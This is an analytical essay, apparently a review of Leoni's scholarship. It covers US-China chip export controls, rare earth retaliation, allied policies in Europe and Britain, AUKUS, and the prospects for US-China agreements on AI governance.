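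These events support the idea that interdependence both hurts and restrains countries, but the restraint came late. China's ability to retaliate was well known in 2023 but did little to restrain Washington, which held back only after factories had run short of magnets. A lack of AI chips makes Chinese AI development more expensive over several years, whereas a lack of magnets can stop an assembly line within weeks, and that gave Beijing an advantage in a negotiation that lasted days. This advantage will shrink if the United States can build its own supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, an American rare earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

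The October rules are awkward for Leoni's view, set out less than a month later in his November commentary, that Beijing is "reluctant to commit coercive tools" in international crises. He was writing mainly about wars and diplomacy, and he acknowledged that Beijing uses non-military coercion. But by claiming the right to license products made all over the world, Beijing directly threatened the economic order that he says China avoids damaging. One could reply that Beijing suspended the rules before most of them took effect and got something in return, which is fairly cautious behaviour. *Tech War 2.0* (2025), from the European Union's security think tank, EUISS, takes the darker view that China's mineral restrictions in 2025 moved the contest into a more dangerous phase.

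### The H200 rule

Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales went well beyond the H20 deal, because the H200's performance score is more than six times the H20's. Under a rule the Commerce Department issued in January 2026, officials consider each export application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and has memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Previously, they presumed they would refuse such applications. Nvidia may send China at most half as many of a given chip as it sells to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. Because they pass through the country, the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

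Beijing was unenthusiastic. In 2025 it had discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns, and in January 2026 Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that the H200 was not permitted. Later reports said Beijing had approved purchases by a few large technology companies. In late February Nvidia said it had still earned nothing from H200 sales to China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in.

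Chinese AI companies want the best processors they can get, but their government wants them to buy from Huawei so that Washington cannot cut them off again. This looks like a Chinese version of Leoni's economy-security conundrum. *The Defensive Aggressor*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that Chinese leaders regard self-reliance as largely defensive, though in Washington it often looks like an attempt to overtake the United States.

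### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Before the sanctions, Chinese efforts to make sophisticated chips had little success, and even Huawei preferred to buy high-end chips from established foreign companies. Tsinghua CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published an argument that American sanctions therefore gave the domestic industry an important boost. This is plausible, because foundries improve with volume and SMIC could not get the orders it needed while its potential customers were buying from TSMC. American controls led those customers to order from SMIC instead. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, which many people had thought incapable of making one.

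Supporters of strict controls reply that China would have pursued self-reliance in chips anyway. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published Made in China 2025 the following year, well before the sanctions on Huawei. Supporters also argue that a ban on chips gives Chinese foundries more customers, while a ban on chipmaking tools limits how many good chips those foundries can make. If that is right, the worst policy would be to block chips but sell tools, and the self-reliance argument mostly supports tighter controls on tools.

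Estimates of Chinese output so far support the case for export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year; Nvidia sells millions. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, forecast in December 2025 that even on generous assumptions Huawei's 2026 output would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster. Both men favour controls, and American officials have underestimated Huawei before. Still, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was.

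Smuggling reduces the effect of the export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the median is about right, smugglers brought in more than half as many AI chips that year as Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department revealed a case in which a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that their AI chips remain where they are supposed to be.

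Chinese AI has kept improving despite the export controls. Kynge (2026), in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, describes Chinese models as catching up with their American rivals, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Few supporters of the controls expected them to do so. The quality of the best Chinese model is a poor measure of the controls' effect, because a developer can save computing power with better methods, rent chips in another country or learn from the outputs of American models. A shortage of computing power should show more clearly in how many people and AI agents Chinese companies can serve at once, and at what price.

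### A trend or a swing?

If decoupling is ingrained, as the sanctions chapter argues, the concessions of 2025 and 2026 are interruptions to it. Leoni's conundrum suggests instead that policy is likely to swing between profit and security. In *Sino-western relations in the post-Trump era*, a chapter of his book on China's rise, Leoni (2024) had already doubted whether some of the Western countries that followed Trump's first-term hard line had really stopped putting economic interests first.

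The conundrum explains the H200 decision fairly well. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for access to a market he valued at $50 billion a year, and the government took a share of the revenue. Officials also argued that the sales served security, because Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia's chips and software will be slower to build up Huawei. The conundrum explains the H20 decision less well. Washington gave up some control over chips to get magnets, which it needed for weapons as well as cars, so there were security interests on both sides of the bargain. Deterrence, the subject of Leoni's fourth chapter, explains that exchange better than a shift towards profit does.

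The conundrum risks explaining too much. If tighter controls show security winning and looser ones show commerce winning, no change in policy could count against it. Leoni does not offer a rule for predicting when each will prevail. Events in 2025 suggest that Washington loosens controls when China can retaliate quickly, and loosens them least where the technology matters most. It kept its restrictions on chipmaking tools throughout the year, and the January 2026 rule still left out Nvidia's B200.

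Christopher Chivvis's report for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also finds continuity in US policy. Biden's officials put technology at the centre of a strategy to preserve American advantages while avoiding war, and Chivvis argues that this strategy has continued into Trump's second term with some adjustments. On that evidence, Leoni's forecast holds for the most advanced chips and the tools that make them. Washington has again allowed sales of chips a generation older, and whether the two economies separate in that part of the market now depends largely on how many Beijing allows its companies to buy.

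## Europe, Italy, Britain and the prospects for agreement on AI

American chip controls work best when allied governments impose similar ones, but those governments have their own trade with China to protect. Leoni sees this as a limit on US policy. An ally that decouples from China loses income, and Washington offers it little extra access to the American market in return, as was the case with the Indo-Pacific framework.

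President Biden met the same reluctance at the G7 summit in Cornwall in June 2021, where he wanted a tougher common line on China. Britain, Canada and France were broadly sympathetic, while Germany, Italy and the European Union were more cautious. Germany alone sold China more than €100 billion in goods that year. The leaders criticised Beijing over Xinjiang and Hong Kong, but they did not promise to trade less with China. They also launched their infrastructure programme for poor countries, which would do little to make up for any sales German carmakers lost in China.

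ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, is under more American pressure than almost any other allied company. The Dutch government has kept it from selling extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict some older equipment too, and Chinese factories rushed to buy what they still could. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 29% in 2023 to about 40% in 2024. The controls therefore cost ASML little at first, but because it came to rely more on Chinese buyers, further controls could cost it more.

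An ally's incentives differ from Washington's because the United States gets much of the security gain, while the ally loses sales and may face retaliation. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars and appliances. American officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia would probably need to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape US restrictions, though the Dutch said they were acting on their own concerns about how he ran the company. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, carmakers warned that they would run out of parts, and in November the Dutch suspended the order.

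### Britain after the "Golden Era"

Leoni uses Britain as a case study of an ally in this position. Under David Cameron, British and Chinese leaders spoke of a "Golden Era" between their countries. The Wire China's *Martin Thorley on How the UK-China Golden Era Lost Its Shine* (2026) describes closer ties with the City of London, Chinese involvement in British nuclear energy and Britain's membership of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank based in China.

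In *The end of the 'Golden era'?*, a King's College London essay written early in the pandemic, Leoni described two camps in the British debate about China. He placed big companies such as HSBC and Shell in the camp that favoured engagement. The wary camp included the intelligence agencies and around forty Conservative MPs, who had rebelled in March 2020 over Huawei's part in Britain's 5G mobile network. He thought China was dividing countries internally more than from one another, and that American power might not survive without loyal allies.

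Leoni (2022), in *The end of the "Golden Era"?*, argues that London's official position towards China shifted to diplomatic and military tension and closer scrutiny of economic ties, mainly because of American pressure, but that this did not change the structure of the economic relationship.

In *Huawei and the Great Decoupling*, the former British intelligence officer Nigel Inkster puts more weight on China's own behaviour, including the early cover-up of Covid-19, the repression of the Uighurs and the national security law in Hong Kong. The order of events on Huawei favours Leoni. In January 2020 Boris Johnson gave the company a limited role in 5G despite months of American lobbying. In May, Washington restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American tools. Britain's cyber security agency then advised that Huawei would have to use unfamiliar chips whose security would be very hard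 to check, and the government banned its 5G equipment on 14 July. After lobbying had failed, American export controls changed the product Britain was buying. The Hong Kong law, two weeks before the ban, probably made the decision easier to defend.

Trade figures partly support Leoni's second claim. Britain's share of the Chinese market fell in 2016 and 2018, during the Golden Era. It rose to its second-highest level in at least eight years in 2022, when Rishi Sunak declared the era over, according to The Telegraph's *Why Starmer's great China reset risks disaster for Britain* (2024). Charlie Parton, a former diplomat quoted there, says exporters succeed by having the right goods at the right price, whatever the politics. If he is right, a harder line may put less of allies' income at risk than Leoni's argument assumes. Australia fared worse when Beijing restricted its barley, wine and coal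 in 2020, after Canberra called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Australian exporters did find other buyers for much of what they had sold to China.

Investment changed more than trade. In November 2022, months after Leoni's article appeared, the British government bought a Chinese state company out of the planned Sizewell C nuclear plant and ordered Nexperia to sell most of its chip factory in Newport, Wales. A study described in King's College London's *Reliance on superpowers leaves key UK industry exposed to trade war* found more Chinese investment in British semiconductor companies than people had realised, but no coordinated control. Joseph Baines, who co-wrote the study, warns that these links could expose the companies to American pressure.

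Leoni discussed such pressure in July 2023 with MPs examining the Atlantic Declaration, in which Biden and Sunak had agreed to cooperate on critical minerals, AI and defence. Biden had also promised to ask Congress to make Britain a "domestic source" under the Defense Production Act, the American law for mobilising industry for national defence. Leoni told the MPs that British companies could win contracts and that the change would speed up AUKUS. But the law refers to a "reasonable expectation" about supply, and he feared that in a crisis this might become the kind of pressure Britain had felt over Huawei. Britain could then run short of goods it was sending to America. His evidence also suggested that this risk was remote, because Canada was already a domestic source and its suppliers had received only about $50 million in contracts, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral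 evidence* (2023).

An MP pointed out that Congress had dropped a similar provision the year before. Leoni still thought this one was very likely to pass under Biden, and Congress approved it that December. The same defence act also opened the way to licence-free defence trade among the AUKUS countries, as a British minister told the Commons in a debate published by Parallel Parliament.

Leoni also warned of a dilemma over the CPTPP, the trade agreement that eleven countries made after Trump withdrew the United States from the TPP. As a member, Britain would have to take a position on applications from both China and Taiwan. The MP Anthony Mangnall called this a red herring because China was so far from meeting the standards. Britain joined in December 2024, and China is still an applicant, according to the UK government's *Information note on FTA and CPTPP accession*. The members have so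 far avoided deciding on the Chinese and Taiwanese applications. In June 2026 they agreed instead to begin preparatory talks with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, as Bryant (2026) reports in *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade*.

Keir Starmer's government promised a long-term strategy towards China and carried out an audit of the relationship, but the foreign secretary, David Lammy, told Parliament that most of the detail was too sensitive to publish, Egypt Independent reports. In April 2026 the heads of the Confederation of British Industry and the China-Britain Business Council told MPs that engaging with China was essential for growth, according to a summary of the Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026). The commentator Vincent James Hooper describes Starmer's aim as a transactional relationship that keeps security concerns separate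 from trade. Leoni's conundrum implies that separating the two should be easier for whisky than for chips, which have both commercial and military uses. His 2020 forecast that Britain would muddle through and avoid a simple choice for or against China has held up well.

### Italy and the middle powers

According to his King's College London page, between 2020 and 2022 Leoni helped Italy's defence staff write the *Future Trends Concept 2040+*, the first Italian document of its kind that civilians and the military produced together. It covers geopolitical, technological, environmental and economic trends. Because it is a collective official document, its judgements on technology are not necessarily his. He also wrote about AUKUS and submarine rearmament in May 2023 for a series aimed at Italy's parliament and foreign ministry, and he lectures every year at the country's senior defence college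 in Rome.

Italy's record fits his conundrum, though this is an inference from his work. In 2019 it became the only G7 country to join the Belt and Road Initiative, China's global infrastructure programme, hoping to sell more to China. By 2022 its annual exports to China had grown from about €13 billion to €16 billion, while its imports had risen from about €32 billion to €57 billion. In 2021 Mario Draghi's government blocked a Chinese company from buying LPE, a small Italian maker of chip equipment. Giorgia Meloni took Italy out of the Belt and Road in December 2023 but still wanted trade with China, and the following July she went to Beijing and signed a three-year plan for economic cooperation.

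Leoni leads a research group on "middlepowermanship", which studies how countries such as Brazil, South Korea, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the EU, handle competition between the great powers. A middle power has regional or specialised influence but cannot set the terms of that competition. In a 2023 article, Leoni asked whether Washington could persuade India to help contain China. Washington sees the Quad, its grouping with India, Japan and Australia, as a way to do this, but India may not.

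The United Arab Emirates has dealt with the problem in AI by choosing its partners issue by issue. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment and in April 2024 received $1.5 billion from Microsoft. The country had joined BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia, that January. A government that wants American processors may have to accept American conditions on who else supplies its data centres, but so far it can choose its other partners.

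### AUKUS and the return of blocs

AUKUS leaves its members much less freedom. In *Fortress AUKUS*, Tzinieris and Leoni (2025) call it "order-engineering", an attempt by Washington and its allies to preserve American supremacy in the region. The older liberal order was open even to potential rivals, as long as they accepted rules that suited the United States. They argue that Washington is replacing it with a smaller group of trusted countries that share military technology and supply chains and exclude China.

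They expect the pact to become nearly irreversible, an idea they take from debates about nuclear disarmament. Early steps are easy to undo, but each later one makes leaving harder. Australia is spending an estimated A$368 billion on submarines whose reactors it cannot build. It will train workers and create shipyards that depend on the programme, and a government that has already abandoned a French submarine deal will not want to fail again. In 2025 the Pentagon reviewed the pact and the Trump administration kept it. This is mild support for the argument, since most of the obstacles to leaving have yet to build up. Australia is due to receive three American submarines in the early 2030s and the first of its own new class in the early 2040s.

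The pact's exclusiveness builds trust among its members but causes resentment outside it. In a 2023 King's College London interview, *Unravelling the AUKUS Security Pact*, Leoni said that Malaysia and Indonesia had at first worried about nuclear proliferation, while the Philippines, Vietnam and Singapore approved, and Thailand and several other Southeast Asian countries kept quiet. He thought AUKUS could remain a "lame duck" unless it expanded. The 2025 article suggests admitting countries in the region that share the members' values and strategic outlook, but each new member would make sensitive technology harder to protect.

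In "The Uneven Geostrategic Competition of the New Type of Cold War", the fifth chapter of *A New Cold War*, Leoni finds that military rivalry, like economic rivalry, is a source of both restraint and instability. The competition is uneven because the United States has several thousand nuclear warheads, eleven large aircraft carriers and dozens of treaty allies, while China has several hundred warheads, three carriers and one treaty ally, North Korea. But China's navy has more ships and would be fighting close to home. Washington and Moscow reached their main arms agreements once their nuclear forces were roughly equal, but Beijing has refused to negotiate limits while its arsenal is so much smaller.

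The book's sixth chapter considers what geopolitical blocs might look like. According to the publisher's summary, the new type of cold war makes a return to bloc politics possible, which is a cautious claim. AUKUS looks like the core of a bloc, and the chip controls have drawn in the Netherlands and Japan. But India, the Emirates and much of Southeast Asia buy from both sides, and countries that cooperate on submarines or advanced chips need not align on everything else.

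### What Leoni has said about AI

Leoni's work on AUKUS treats AI mainly as a military technology. The pact's second pillar covers AI, autonomous systems, quantum technology, cyber capabilities and hypersonic missiles. In the 2023 interview he says this pillar is meant to keep a lead over China and may produce results long before the submarines arrive. He also expects each country to be reluctant to share its most sensitive technology. The 2025 article adds that the submarines will themselves carry AI, so trouble in one pillar could spread to the other.

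One AUKUS project uses AI on patrol aircraft to process sound from sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. Each country's aircraft are meant to use the others' sensors, so the project integrates the three forces as well as improving their equipment. It could also affect nuclear deterrence because, as Tzinieris and Leoni note, tracking an opponent's nuclear-armed submarines can alter the strategic balance between the United States and China. If AI made submarines much easier to find, China would have a reason to build more warheads and to distrust any limit on AI that left the United States ahead.

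When Leoni gave evidence to Parliament, an MP asked him about China's expected absence from the AI safety summit that Britain was planning. Leoni said China was unlikely to engage further. He said the United States and China had both learned that interdependence could be used as a weapon, and that where Beijing could not impose its own standards, it would prefer to build its own international regimes. He added, "I do not know so much about AI", and said he was thinking of geopolitical frameworks.

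Leoni was wrong about the summit, because four months later China attended it at Bletchley Park and signed a declaration on AI risks alongside the United States. But he was right about rival institutions, as Beijing announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025. Governments have also not divided neatly into blocs over AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the joint statement, while the United States and Britain refused.

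### Prospects for a US-China agreement

Leoni's framework has implications for AI agreements, although it includes no theory of them. Advanced AI could bring both economic growth and military power, so a binding limit would require each government to give up some of both and trust that its rival had done the same. Neither is likely to accept this while it thinks it can lead or catch up. But the two economies still depend on each other, and a crisis could damage both. That leaves room for narrow deals that reduce a shared danger without changing who is ahead. In November 2024, for instance, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

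After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

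An incident channel is useful even between governments that distrust each other, because an AI agent that escapes its developer's control could look like a deliberate attack. Neither side has to give up computing power to have one. The military promise would matter more, but it is vague, since a commander who approves a hundred targets an hour from an AI's list is still "involved" in each decision. Neither government has announced a way to check what the other's commanders do.

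These results fit the framework but give it little support, because other theories predict them too. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, when they traded very little, so fear of an accident can produce a narrow deal without economic dependence. They later agreed binding limits on missiles, partly because each could count the other's launchers from space. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. The difficulty of checking compliance may therefore block a treaty on AI as much as the conundrum does. If engineers found a reliable way to check how a rival uses its chips, and Washington and Beijing still refused limits, Leoni's explanation would look stronger.

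Susan Thornton, a former senior American diplomat, and Kerry Brown, a China specialist at King's, are more hopeful. In November 2026 they called for a more proportionate assessment of China's rise that focuses on economic competition, technological change and shared interests rather than treating Beijing as an existential threat, according to King's College London's *New report calls for a more pragmatic and proportionate approach to China*. Leoni also wants Washington to manage the relationship, but a calmer assessment would not remove the conundrum he describes. It could still affect AI policy, because a government that sees China as a threat to its existence will find almost any concession too dangerous, but it can accept some Chinese progress in exchange for an agreement if it sees China as a strong competitor.
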